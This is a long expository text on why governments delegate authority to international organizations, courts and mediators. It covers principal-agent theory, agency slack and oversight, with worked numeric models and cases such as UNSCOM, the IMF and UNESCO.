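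Economists have long made the same argument for independent central banks, and Majone's *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) applies it to the European Union. Majone argues that a government delegating to save effort should choose a faithful agent and supervise it closely, while one delegating to make its promises credible should choose an agent whose values visibly differ from its own and leave it alone. If it could still give the agent orders, delegating would give nobody more reason to trust the government's promises.

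In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), a history of the bargains that created the European Union, Andrew Moravcsik concluded that governments had delegated and pooled authority mainly to stop one another from backing out of agreements. He also argued that they had seldom needed European officials to supply ideas or broker the major treaties. His account therefore supports independence as a way to secure commitments, but it suggests that officials such as Tolba matter less when governments are well informed and have strong reasons to reach a deal themselves.

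A body can also lose its independence after states have granted it. Majone (2000) argued that the European Commission was becoming more political and more dependent on the European Parliament, which made its commitments less credible. He proposed giving more power to independent European agencies.

If Majone is right about the two motives, governments should constrain an agent less when they delegate for credibility than when they delegate for efficiency. Franchino (2002) tested this on 601 provisions of EU legislation that gave powers to the Commission and found that constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility. The motive behind a legal provision is hard to identify, so this does not refute Majone. But it suggests that governments still constrain an agent when they want others to believe their commitments. They may want to be bound on one matter while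 keeping the agent out of others.

Courts are the clearest case of governments delegating to someone they do not expect to take orders. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, calls international judges trustees. States choose trustees for their personal or professional reputation, let them decide by their own judgement or professional standards, and give them authority to act on behalf of someone else. A trustee who visibly gives in to pressure loses the reputation that made them useful. Alter argues that judges may therefore accept a political penalty rather than damage their standing as judges.

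This matters more as international courts multiply. Alter counted seven permanent international courts in 1985 and 26 by 2008. They had issued more than 15,000 decisions, opinions and rulings, 69% of them since 1990.

Some scholars doubt that the judges are so free. The lawyer Paul Stephan argues that judges who know their governments can replace them have a reason not to upset those governments. Alter replies that this is almost impossible to disprove. One can say that the judges feared punishment if they rule as powerful states wish, and that punishment was too difficult if they don't. Scholars have used the same theory to argue both that governments control the European Court of Justice and that it is fairly autonomous.

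Alter argues that governments' power to rewrite a court's mandate or replace its judges is harder to use, and less effective, than it looks. She accepts that governments can influence courts in other ways, by settling a case before it reaches the judges, arguing publicly that a ruling is wrong, refusing to comply or leaving the court altogether. The WTO is a difficult case for her argument because the United States blocked new appointments to its appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A reputation for independence may protect the way judges decide cases, but it cannot keep a court working if a state can block appointments.

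### When a biased mediator is more credible

The inspector example assumed fixed error rates. In practice, how often a source tells the truth depends on what it wants, so a neutral party can be less credible than a biased one. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, shows this for mediators, who carry information and advice between the sides of a dispute but cannot impose a settlement.

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. He sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri answered. "The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he sympathized with Britain and had a reason to give the warning even if it was false. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin took part in talks with the Serbian leader,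 Slobodan Milosevic. The Russians had warned Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic could believe the warning because Russia was on his side.

Kydd's model shows why a neutral mediator would not necessarily have done better than Haig. Suppose a government holds 60% of a disputed territory and thinks there is an even chance that its opponent would go to war over this division. The mediator has a clue about whether the opponent would fight, and the clue is right six times in ten. With Kydd's illustrative values, a government that trusts the mediator will keep 50% of the territory if it hears that the opponent is probably unwilling to fight. If it hears that the opponent is probably willing, it will keep only about 42%, because a larger concession makes war less likely.

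Now suppose the clue suggests that the opponent is unwilling to fight. If the mediator reports this honestly, the government makes the smaller concession and the risk of war is 20%. If the mediator lies and says the opponent will probably fight, the risk falls to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always give this warning. The government can work this out, so it learns nothing from the warning, even when the danger is real.

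A useful mediator is somewhat biased towards the government it is advising, because wanting the government to keep more territory gives it a reason to be honest. With the same values, and if war would harm the mediator as much as it would harm the government, the mediator tells the truth when it puts between about 0.78 and 1.38 times as much weight on the government's share as the government does. A mediator that puts less weight on that share exaggerates the danger to get a larger concession, and one that puts more weight on it would hide a real danger to prevent a concession.

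The evidence for this is mixed. Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones, but that may be because outsiders step in as neutrals when a conflict is already hard to end. The Kosovo case is also disputed. Andrew Stigler argues that Russia's aims no longer matched Milosevic's by then, and that the threat of invasion was not important. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues used data on contentious issues from 1816 to 2001 and found support for Kydd's argument about bias, but also identified ways in which unbiased mediators can become credible. Mediation was more successful when the mediator was a democracy and when the two sides belonged to more of the same international organizations.

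Kydd's result also depends on the task. It applies when a mediator privately tells one side how determined the other is, the listener cannot check the claim, and the mediator has no reputation to protect. When the task is to build trust between two parties, Kydd (2006) finds that mediators who favour one side or want only cooperation are ineffective. In a single encounter, a credible mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and must not be hurt too much by conflict. A mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can be credible despite a limited amount of bias or indifference.

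Thompson and Kydd reach different conclusions partly because they mean different things by neutrality. Kydd's neutral mediator has no preference about the terms of a settlement, whereas the members of Thompson's neutral Council have many different preferences. The Council's approval is informative because some members might well have refused it. A strong state that needs to convince many governments with conflicting interests has good reason to use a body like the Council, since an adviser biased towards one government would not convince the rest.

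Inspectors also differ from Kydd's mediator in that they can publish measurements for others to check and expect to report again, so false reports could damage their reputation. But inspectors who cared most about preventing war might be tempted to play down a violation that could start one. To be credible, they have to care more about reporting accurately than about what governments will do with their findings.

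## States as principals and secretariats as agents

Governments that hire an inspector cannot be sure that the inspector will care about accuracy, or even work hard. Anyone who delegates a job has this problem. Economists developed principal-agent theory to study the problem in firms, and political scientists then used the theory to study how legislatures control bureaucracies. Hawkins and colleagues applied it to international organizations, partly to make sense of two opposite complaints. Protesters at the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle thought that international bureaucracies had escaped all control, while other critics saw them as tools that powerful countries used to impose their will. Hawkins and colleagues answer that some organizations have more freedom than others, and that the theory can help explain why.

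### Slack, discretion and autonomy

Agency slack occurs when an agent acts independently in ways its principal does not want. Suppose governments hire staff to set fishing quotas. Staff who copy last year's figures to avoid the work of counting the fish are shirking. If they count carefully but set lower quotas than the governments asked for, because they care more about conservation, this is called slippage.

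Discretion is freedom that the principal gives on purpose, by setting a goal and leaving the means open. A commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill gives him much more discretion over tactics than one who orders a frontal assault at noon. Büthe (2007) writes in a review of *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* that discretion falls as the principal's rules become more precise.

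Autonomy is the room an agent has for independent action once the principal's controls are in place. It exists because those controls never work perfectly, not because the principal chooses it. An agent can use autonomy to help or harm the principal, whereas slack is by definition unwanted. An agent with wide discretion and strict supervision may have less autonomy than one with detailed rules that nobody enforces.

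Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the difference with UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The inspectors could visit sites that neither Iraq nor the Council had named and decide how to gather evidence. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the inspectors still had little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

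Tierney, one of the four authors, later gave a different account of the same inspectors in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (2008). Individual governments, Tierney found, had little success in steering them. Despite American objections, UNSCOM set up its own unit to analyse intelligence, and in 1995, despite Russian objections, it set up another to uncover Iraqi concealment. Before the 2003 war, the United States wanted UNSCOM's successor or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to report that Iraq was in serious breach of its obligations and posed a direct threat. It could do very little to shape their reports, although neither body would certify that Iraq had fully complied. The inspectors were certainly under pressure, but pressure from one government is not the same as control by the Council. The earlier example still shows why discretion and autonomy differ, but the inspectors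 probably had more autonomy than it suggests.

The term "agent" does not imply obedience. Tierney calls even judges agents because states gave them authority on conditions, though Alter calls them trustees. A lobby group or newspaper may influence a secretariat, but it is not a principal because it did not grant the secretariat's authority and cannot revoke it.

Even with a loyal agent, principals have to write instructions and check the agent's work. Hawkins and colleagues count this effort, together with the harm from slack, as agency losses. States should delegate only if they expect to gain more than they lose.

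### What states gain

Hawkins and colleagues list six benefits of delegation. One is specialization, since a secretariat can employ economists or doctors whom many governments could not afford to employ themselves. Another is help with spillovers, the effects of one country's policy on others, which are like the soot from Keohane's paint factory.

Secretariats can also make collective decisions easier. Suppose three governments are choosing a headquarters. One ranks Geneva first, then Nairobi, then Vienna. Another ranks Nairobi first, then Vienna, then Geneva. The third ranks Vienna first, then Geneva, then Nairobi. Two of the three prefer Geneva to Nairobi, two prefer Nairobi to Vienna, and two prefer Vienna to Geneva. Whichever city they choose, a majority would rather have a different one, so they could keep voting without ever settling on a city. The governments can prevent this by letting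 an official decide which options come to a vote and in what order, though this gives the official a lot of influence over the result.

States may also delegate to settle disputes, as France and New Zealand did over the *Rainbow Warrior*, or to make their promises credible, as EU governments do over subsidies. Finally, a government can delegate to lock in a policy against its successors. Moravcsik made this argument about the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Governments of newly established democracies were the main supporters of binding enforcement, and he attributed their support to fear that a future government at home might end democracy. As with subsidies, locking in a policy works only if governments cannot give the agent orders.

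### When delegation is worth the loss

A simple spatial model shows how states might weigh these gains against agency losses. Policies are points on a line, and a government's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and the policy it prefers.

Suppose a government has to set quarantine rules for a new disease. It wants an outcome of 0, where the rules are exactly as strict as it thinks the danger justifies. Positive outcomes are too strict and negative ones too lax. The government does not know how dangerous the disease is, so if it chooses the rules itself, they are equally likely to be 2 too strict or 2 too lax. Its loss is the squared error, which is 4 in both cases. In this model, the expected loss from acting alone always equals the variance of the unknown shock, which is also 4 here.

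A secretariat of doctors can find out how dangerous the disease is and adjust the rules accordingly. But the doctors are more cautious than the government, so they aim for an outcome of *b* instead of the 0 that the government wants. Delegating therefore gives the government a loss of *b*², plus what it spends on oversight. If it decides for itself, knowing less than the doctors, its loss is 4. If oversight adds 0.5 and *b* is 1, the total loss from delegating is 1.5, so the government delegates. If *b* is 2.5, the total is 6.75, so the government does better to decide for itself. The two options are equal when *b* is √3.5, or about 1.87.

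Now suppose two governments share the secretariat. One wants 0, and the other wants 3 because its hospitals are weaker. The doctors aim halfway between them, at 1.5. Each government loses 1.5² + 0.5 = 2.75, which is less than the 4 it would lose alone, so both delegate. If the second government wants 6 and the doctors aim at 3, each loses 3² + 0.5 = 9.5, and neither delegates. The governments now want such different things that no single set of rules suits both, even though the doctors are as knowledgeable and impartial as before.

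These results depend on several assumptions:

- The governments know in advance what the doctors will aim at.
- The doctors learn the size of the shock exactly and remove all of it.
- Oversight costs each government a fixed amount and does not change what the doctors do.
- Each government faces a shock of the same size if it acts alone, and its rules do not affect the other country.
- A government must either hand over the whole decision or keep it.

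Changing the assumptions can make delegation more or less attractive. If the doctors could remove only half of each error, the loss from delegating would rise by 1, and a government would accept a *b* of at most about 1.58. If lax rules in one country spread the disease to the other, the governments would lose more by acting alone and would accept doctors whose aims were further from their own.

The two-government example illustrates one limit on delegation that Hawkins and colleagues identify. For given benefits, states become less likely to delegate as their preferences diverge. Awad and Riquelme's model implies the same.

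Models of this kind usually also predict that states will give an agent less discretion the more its aims differ from theirs. Officials of existing organizations, who often help states design new ones, are at least one exception. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) reports that these officials gain discretion over the design even when they openly oppose what states want. It argues that discretion "sweetens the pot". States that need the officials' help may have to offer them a say in the result, whereas the doctors in the example work for just their usual pay.

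States are also less likely to delegate when an organization's voting rules do not match the real distribution of power. Suppose a powerful government wants 0 and two weaker ones want 3. With one vote each, the weaker governments can tell the secretariat to aim at 3. The powerful government would lose 9.5 by joining, so it stays out. If votes reflect power and the secretariat therefore aims at 1.5, each government loses 2.75 and all three join.

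The World Bank's voting rules reflect power in this way. Its board decides most matters by a majority of shares, and Tierney calculated in 2008 that as few as eight of its members could form that majority. Changing the Bank's basic rules takes 85% of the votes, and only the United States has more than 15%, so it can block such a change by itself. In the World Health Organization's assembly, by contrast, every member has one vote. The theory predicts that a powerful government will be more willing to give control over its money to the Bank than to a body like the assembly.

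### How states control their agents

States can limit slack before and after a secretariat starts work. Cortell and Peterson's *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* takes four means of control from a study of the US Congress by the political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins. These are contract design, staff selection, monitoring and reporting, and checks by other bodies. States can also punish an agent, for instance by cutting its budget.

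States can use the contract to set detailed rules for how the staff work, as well as what they must achieve. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors must give 120 hours' notice before visiting a plant that makes certain widely used industrial chemicals, and the inspection can last no more than 24 hours unless the host country agrees to extend it. These rules protect companies from disruption, but the notice also gives anyone who is cheating time to prepare.

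Limits on discretion can make delegation worthwhile when a government would otherwise refuse it. Epstein and O'Halloran (2007), in *Sovereignty and Delegation in International Organizations*, describe discretion as the distance that an organization may move policy from the status quo. In the quarantine example, the government would not delegate to doctors who wanted rules 2.5 stricter than it did. Suppose it lets them change the current rules by no more than 2. If the disease is more dangerous than expected, the rules are 2 too lax. The doctors tighten them by 2, and the government gets the rules it wants. If the disease is milder than expected, the rules are already 2 too strict, and the doctors tighten them by another 0.5. The average loss, including oversight, is (0 + 2.5²)/2 + 0.5 = 3.625. This is less than the loss of 4 from keeping the current rules, so the government delegates.

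States can avoid some slack by screening staff, choosing people who already share their goals or whom they trust to be neutral. In January 2000 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, proposed UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, as head of the new inspectorate for Iraq, UNMOVIC. Russia, China and France objected, and the Security Council instead agreed on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Screening takes less effort than constant supervision, but states have to judge people before seeing how they will do the job.

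**Monitoring and reporting.** Staff usually know more about their work than governments do, so governments require them to report on it. Blix had to report to the Council every three months, after consulting a panel of commissioners from UN member states. Reports help only if someone reads them and can tell whether they are accurate. Governments can also rely partly on complaints from outsiders, as they do with trade barriers.

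States can check an agent by creating a second one with a reason to find fault with it. The European Court of Auditors examines the EU's spending every year, and the European Parliament uses its reports to help decide whether to approve the European Commission's management of the budget. The auditors gain nothing from hiding the Commission's mistakes. But they need money and staff, and someone has to check their work too.

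Governments can punish an organization by dismissing its head, withholding money or leaving. In 1984 the United States withdrew from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, which lost about a quarter of its budget as a result. The US accused UNESCO of attacking press freedom and of giving communist and developing countries a platform against the West. Britain left the following year. *Regaining control of errant agents?* (2017) compares two cases of slack, in which an agent acts against its principals' wishes, and suggests that governments restore control more easily when they can credibly threaten measures such as budget cuts.

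States used several of these controls together when they replaced UNSCOM. UNSCOM's staff had been outside the normal UN personnel rules, and some did not have to promise not to represent their own governments. In 1998 and 1999 credible evidence emerged that American intelligence officers had gone into Iraq with the inspectors and planted listening devices. By then Iraq was refusing to readmit UNSCOM, and the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNMOVIC's staff came under UN rules on neutrality and could give information to governments only through approved channels. The Council also abolished the post of deputy chairman, which an American had always held. These controls were meant to stop any one government from using the inspectors for its own purposes, as well as to stop the inspectors from pursuing goals of their own.

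States have generally tightened oversight as secretariats have gained authority and money. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt et al., 2022) attributes this partly to states' belief that some secretariats had exceeded their mandates. However, tighter oversight is itself an agency loss, so states should stop adding controls when the next one would cause a greater loss than the slack it prevents.

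### What the right to leave adds

A state can leave an international organization when it dislikes what the organization does, whereas a legislature cannot leave its country over the actions of a government agency. Epstein and O'Halloran include this option to leave in their model. They also assume that each member benefits more when others join, as with a free-trade agreement, so an important member's exit can make others want to leave too.

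In the model, an organization that wants to keep all its members can require only as much cooperation as its least enthusiastic member will accept. That member gives up the most, because the common policy is furthest from what it would do alone. It also has the most influence, because the organization has to adjust when that member's preferences change. Members that want more cooperation have less influence because they have no reason to leave. If a reluctant member demands too much, however, the organization may do better to let it leave and pursue deeper cooperation among the rest.

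UNESCO toned down its language and reorganized after the withdrawals. Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003, which might mean that leaving had worked as a sanction. But Epstein and O'Halloran point out that, under the same model, the governments might instead have returned because their own preferences had changed or membership had become more valuable. The long delay suggests that leaving is a slow way to control an agent, and a government loses its vote while it is outside. The United States left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, so withdrawal does not necessarily settle the disagreement behind it.

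### Why several principals have less control

In the quarantine example, each government could decide for itself whether to delegate. But once governments have created a secretariat, they usually have to agree before changing its instructions. Tierney calls such a group a collective principal. Its members decide together under a voting rule and give the agent a single contract, which no member can change alone. He compares a member who loses the vote to a voter whose preferred candidate loses an election. The voter may dislike everything the winner does, but that does not mean the winner is failing to represent the district.

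Collective principals find it hard to correct an agent when each member has a veto. In the example of the governments that want 0 and 3, if the doctors moved their aim from 1.5 to 1.8, the government that wants 0 would try to reverse the change, but the government that wants 3 would be better off and would veto the reversal. The same would happen if the doctors moved the other way. As long as their aim stays between 0 and 3, the governments would not agree on a correction.

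The right to leave narrows this range. The government that wants 0 is better off leaving once the doctors aim above 1.87, and the one that wants 3 is better off leaving once they aim below 1.13. Doctors who want to keep both members must therefore aim between 1.13 and 1.87. The range is wider if governments lose more by leaving. Majority voting also narrows the range. If a third government wants 1.5, two of the three governments would gain from moving the doctors back to 1.5 whenever they aim elsewhere.

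The Security Council was united in 1991 when it gave UNSCOM its mandate in Iraq, but by 1998 Russia and France thought the inspectors were too aggressive. They complained to the chairman, Richard Butler, who refused to change course without an instruction from the whole Council, which would have required American and British consent. Russia and France saw this as agency slack, but Butler was following the Council's earlier instructions. In 2003, American officials had the opposite complaint, that the chief inspector, Hans Blix, was not aggressive enough. The veto had made it hard for the Council to grant authority, but it also made it hard for any one member to redirect that authority afterwards.

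The American spying shows the limits of this account. The United States had no authority to give UNSCOM new orders, but it could use some of UNSCOM's staff. Tierney accepts that a study of formal rules alone would miss this. Voting rules show which governments can legally instruct an agent, but a government may be able to influence the agent without instructing it.

Multiple principals each have their own authority over the same agent and can exercise that authority without the others' consent. In the EU, the Commission answers both to the governments in the Council of Ministers and to the European Parliament. In 1999 the entire Commission resigned rather than face a vote of censure in the Parliament, which did not need the governments' permission to hold one. Disagreement within a collective principal often prevents any action, whereas multiple principals may undo each other's orders or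 leave supervision to one another. An agent may be able to play them off against each other, but it may also be unable to satisfy them all.

Scholars who treat each Security Council member as a separate principal will expect the inspectors to respond to complaints from Moscow or Washington, while those who treat the Council as a collective principal will expect them to wait for a joint decision. Tierney argues that the second expectation fits what UNSCOM and UNMOVIC did, and that critics who called the inspectors bad agents had misidentified the inspectors' principal. He also notes that a much larger American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, which suggests that the inspections had worked.

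Principals can also be far removed from the agent that does the work. Citizens elect a government, which appoints an ambassador to the UN. The ambassador votes in the Security Council, the Council instructs the head of an inspectorate, and the head directs the inspectors. Everyone between the citizens and the inspectors is both an agent and a principal.

Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose each of four agents in turn shifts the aim by 0.5 in the same direction. A single shift lowers the original principal's payoff by 0.25, but all four move the outcome by 2 and lower the payoff by 4. In the quarantine example, this would cancel the whole benefit of delegating, even if oversight used no resources. Shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out, so a long chain does not always make the outcome worse. But a long chain makes the outcome harder to trace, because each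 principal mostly hears from the agent directly below it, and that agent has a reason to leave out its own mistakes.

### Where an agent's aims come from

In the quarantine example, the doctors' aim *b* was a given number. Cortell and Peterson object that principal-agent theory often treats the aims of real secretariats the same way. It assumes that these aims differ from those of states, and many versions assume that staff mainly want bigger budgets or more authority. The theory can then show how much freedom a secretariat has, but not how the secretariat will use it.

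Cortell and Peterson look for the staff's aims in their training and shared professional beliefs, as part of a wider account of bureaucratic culture. Doctors in a health organization may come to see themselves as responsible for the world's health, and not just as employees of member governments. But those governments pay them, which gives them a reason to be cautious. Different departments may want different things, and staff on loan from governments are less likely to develop common aims. Because staff may not get what they want, Cortell and Peterson still use principal-agent theory, explaining when a secretariat can change policy by looking at the organization's mandate and voting rules.

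Hawkins and colleagues reply that principal-agent theory is a framework, and that more specific theories have to fill in what principals and agents want. The framework does not require anyone to be selfish or fully informed. In the quarantine example, *b* could be 1 because the doctors want a larger budget or because they want to save more lives, and the government's calculation would be the same. Pollack's (2007) *Principal-Agent Analysis and International Delegation* also defends the approach and argues that some criticisms rest on misunderstandings.

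This reply answers the charge that the theory depends on a cynical view of officials, but a researcher who decides what the agent wanted only after seeing the outcome can still explain almost anything. If a secretariat produces exactly what governments want, its staff may have wanted the same thing, or they may have wanted something else but feared losing their budget. To tell which is true, researchers need evidence of what the staff wanted before governments intervened, such as early drafts or internal proposals.

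## Two rival explanations: state power and bureaucratic authority

The explanations so far assume that governments create an organization because they all expect to gain from it, and that its staff do roughly what members want as long as supervision works. Realists doubt that the gains are so widely shared, and think strong states shape organizations to suit themselves. Scholars who take a sociological approach to bureaucracy doubt that governments stay in charge, because officials can help define the problems that governments then ask them to solve.

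### Organizations as a reflection of power

Mearsheimer (1994) bases the realist case in *The False Promise of International Institutions* on five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some capacity to attack others, no state can be certain what the others intend, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. He argues that these conditions together lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can get relative to their rivals.

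A state in this position cares how a deal divides the gains, as well as how large they are. Suppose a joint satellite programme would give one state a benefit of 10 and its rival a benefit of 6. If the rival counted only its own benefit, it would join. But if it fears what the other state could do with a lead of 4, and counts each point of that lead as a loss of 2, the programme is worth 6 − 2 × 4 = −2 to it, and it stays out. Mearsheimer accepts that even rivals can make deals that roughly match the existing balance of power and guard against cheating, as the superpowers did in their Cold War arms control agreements.

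On the state-power view, the most powerful states write an international organization's rules to keep or increase their share of power, and institutions matter "only on the margins". NATO, for example, helped to prevent a third world war, but Mearsheimer sees it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and credits the peace to the balance of power between the two blocs rather than to NATO itself. He also complains that theories like Keohane's concentrate on trade and the environment, and are of little use where states' interests fundamentally conflict.

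If institutions matter so little, the effort governments put into them is puzzling. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers disliked realism for ideological reasons. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, found this hard to reconcile with the dominance of realist thinking in policy discussions.

NATO's later history does not settle the argument, because the realist prediction is hard to refute. Mearsheimer reported the realist view that, with the Soviet Union gone, NATO had to disappear or rebuild itself around the new distribution of power, which allows for either outcome. NATO has since grown from 16 members to 32. A realist can explain this growth by saying that the strongest state wanted it, though it may look like a failure for realism.

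### Joining because staying out is worse

Weak states often join organizations that mainly serve strong ones. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) attributes this to "go-it-alone power". Strong states can sometimes proceed without weak states, which removes the status quo that the weak states preferred.

Suppose three countries trade on ordinary terms and each gets a payoff of 5. Two of them could form a trade bloc that raises their own payoffs to 7 and draws business away from the third, leaving it with 2. If the third country joins the bloc, it gets 3 and the founders get 8 each. It joins voluntarily because refusing would leave it with 2 rather than restore the original 5, but it is still worse off than if the bloc had never existed.

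Gruber applies this argument to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada signed a trade agreement in 1988, and in 1990 Mexico asked for one too. Gruber argues that Mexico did so because the earlier agreement had left it worse off if it stayed outside. But the Mexican president, Carlos Salinas, was already opening up the economy, and he may have wanted a treaty to make his reforms harder for his successors to undo. Voluntary membership is consistent with both explanations, because it shows only that a government prefers being inside to being outside once the organization exists. It does not show that the organization made the country better off.

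Go-it-alone power also depends on the issue. A country outside a large market or currency area can lose trade and investment, but one outside a treaty to cut pollution may gain, because it gets cleaner air without paying for it. The founders of such a treaty therefore cannot use exclusion as a threat.

In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credited Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions even when concern for the balance of power would suggest staying out, but disagreed with him about why institutions had become stronger and more numerous. Gruber later asked, in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2005), whether unequal power and the threat of a change of government at home might explain why so many newer arrangements are flexible. A reluctant member's next government may be more hostile to the arrangement than its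 present one, and flexible rules would give that government less reason to leave.

### Formal rules and informal overrides

*Controlling Institutions* (Stone, 2011) describes a better bargain for weak states. In this account, strong states accept formal rules that give other members real influence, but keep informal ways to override those rules when the stakes are high. A state that can act alone or work with others outside the organization cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it on an issue it cares about intensely. The other members tolerate some exceptions because the organization is worth more to them with the strong state inside.

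Stone's main evidence comes from the IMF, where the United States has only about 17% of the votes. The IMF's board almost always approves loans unanimously and cannot amend the terms staff have negotiated. Its directors, who represent the member governments, do not see the confidential briefs that set how far the negotiators may compromise. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) argues that these rules appear to protect the staff but also keep most governments out of the negotiations, while American officials have other means of access. The American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips. Senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the details of negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea.

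To see whether this access changed the terms of loans, Stone used IMF records for 96 countries from 1992 to 2002. He sorted loan conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on public debt or reforms to banking, and counted how many categories applied at each review, which averaged about six. He measured a country's importance to the United States by the American foreign aid it received.

If the United States intervenes to help its friends, countries that receive more American aid should face fewer conditions, but only when they badly need the loan, because a government will not use up its influence in Washington on money it doesn't need. Stone found this pattern among vulnerable borrowers with capable administrations, for whom an increase in American aid of one standard deviation reduced the number of categories of conditions by about a third. Aid brought no such reduction for borrowers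 that were less vulnerable than average. Debt and dependence on trade made no difference to the conditions for countries that received no American aid.

Recipients of American aid were also 39% more likely to have a loan programme approved, whereas aid from other rich countries had no discernible effect. Aid recipients may have differed from other borrowers in ways Stone did not measure, but that would not easily explain why aid mattered only when a borrower was vulnerable.

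The same records count against the idea that IMF staff impose as many conditions as they can to extend their influence. If they did, the countries most eager to borrow should have faced the most conditions, but they faced fewer than reluctant borrowers did. Stone concludes that the staff have broad authority outside exceptional cases, and that capture by the strongest member is a greater danger than a runaway bureaucracy.

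The data show how many policy areas the conditions covered, but not how strict the conditions were or who asked whom for a favour. They also leave out anything a country had to do before the board approved its loan. Stone expects American influence to loosen conditions, but some cases point the other way. There is evidence that the United States insisted on intrusive financial conditions for Indonesia over the objections of other board members. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2021) cites an account in which Zimbabwe voted against an American-backed resolution on Iraq, faced a threat of new IMF conditions, and then changed its position in the UN Security Council in 1992.

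Informal influence extends beyond the IMF. When Stone edited a 2013 journal issue on informal governance, he received studies of trade, security, development banks and regional organizations, all arguing that formal rules alone could not explain what happened. These studies show that the practice is widespread, but they can't show how often it decides the outcome, because the journal had asked for papers on informal governance.

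### Why a strong state has to hold back

Institutionalists reply to realists that a strong state needs the other members, who will leave if it dictates everything. Suppose a smaller member gains 3 in a year when the organization follows its rules and loses 5 in a year when the strong state overrides them. If overrides happen in a fraction *q* of years, membership is worth 3(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 3 − 8*q*, in an average year. If leaving is worth 0, the smaller member stays as long as *q* is no more than 3/8. The strong state can override the rules in urgent cases, but it has to let the organization follow them in most years.

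The restraint this requires depends on the smaller member's alternatives. If it could join a rival organization worth 1 a year, it would stay only if overrides occurred in at most 1/4 of years. If leaving would cost it 2 a year, as it might when a strong state has go-it-alone power, it would accept overrides in up to 5/8 of years. The institutionalist reply is therefore weakest in the situations Gruber describes.

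Malis and colleagues include the staff in a similar model. In it, the staff want to get as many projects approved as possible and dislike being outvoted. They therefore recommend some projects that have only moderate public value but are politically useful to the strong state, even if it has not asked them to. The other members accept this because they benefit from the strong state's money and the staff's expertise on other projects. If the staff became too good at identifying projects of public value, the strong state would get fewer of its own projects approved and might leave. These results come from a model and not from evidence about a real organization, but they give a reason not to treat a lack of visible pressure as proof that staff are independent.

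A strong state may not show restraint even when it needs other states to stay in the organization. Stone judges that the IMF has favoured American preferences so heavily that it has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. Poor countries in a financial crisis may have nowhere else to borrow, so they can remain members long after they lose faith in the organization.

### Why strong states often prefer informal forums

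Governments can avoid some of these problems by not creating a secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, explain this choice mainly by efficiency. When governments are unsure what others want or how a problem will develop, an informal forum lets them look for a solution at low risk, and a formal organization can then carry it out. A forum is also fast and flexible, and governments that want ambiguity and weak enforcement may choose it over a formal organization. For example, bank supervisors in the Basel Committee agree on standards that have no legal force, and each country implements them in its own way.

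Most of this argument concerns states of similar power. *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger 2016) starts instead from politics inside powerful states. A president who doubts that the legislature will approve a treaty can sign a non-binding memorandum. Regulators who are independent at home may prefer a forum they can run without interference from politicians. If governments disagree about whether to create a formal body, power helps decide whose preference prevails.

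By Roger's count, informal bodies made up about a third of all intergovernmental organizations by 2005. The nature of the problem does not fully explain their growth, since regional bodies against money laundering do much the same work but differ in how formal they are. The founding document of the Asia-Pacific body states that its authority does not come from a treaty. Roger compared organizations founded between 1950 and 2005 and found that the nature of the problem mattered to some extent, but that domestic constraints and the independence of officials in powerful states also played a large part.

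The two accounts differ on whether informal forums are likely to work. If governments choose them for efficiency, the forums should usually suit their tasks. If a president chooses one to bypass the legislature, it may lack the monitoring its task needs. Its lack of a secretariat is then little evidence of whether one would have been useful.

States also exercise power by choosing the forum. Stone describes how the United States moved much of its economic diplomacy from the G7 to the G20 with little difficulty, because other members had valued the G7 mainly as a way to deal closely with Washington. But he expected the G20 to be harder to steer because its members have more varied interests.

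### Authority that comes from expertise

Realists and institutionalists both treat international organizations mainly as tools of governments. Barnett and Finnemore argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that these organizations' officials can have power of their own, even without money or troops. They build on the sociologist Max Weber, who traced the authority of bureaucracies to their impersonal rules and specialized knowledge. People are more willing to comply with officials who seem to be only applying rules rather than exercising power. The World Bank, for example, has had far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest, because of its staff's reputation for expertise and political neutrality.

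Officials can use this authority to define the problems they work on. After the Cold War, for example, UN officials argued that security meant the safety of individuals as well as of states. Abuses inside a country then became a reason for the UN to intervene. Institutionalists usually take the problem as given and ask what kind of body would solve it most efficiently. Barnett and Finnemore argue that the organization may have helped create demand for its own services.

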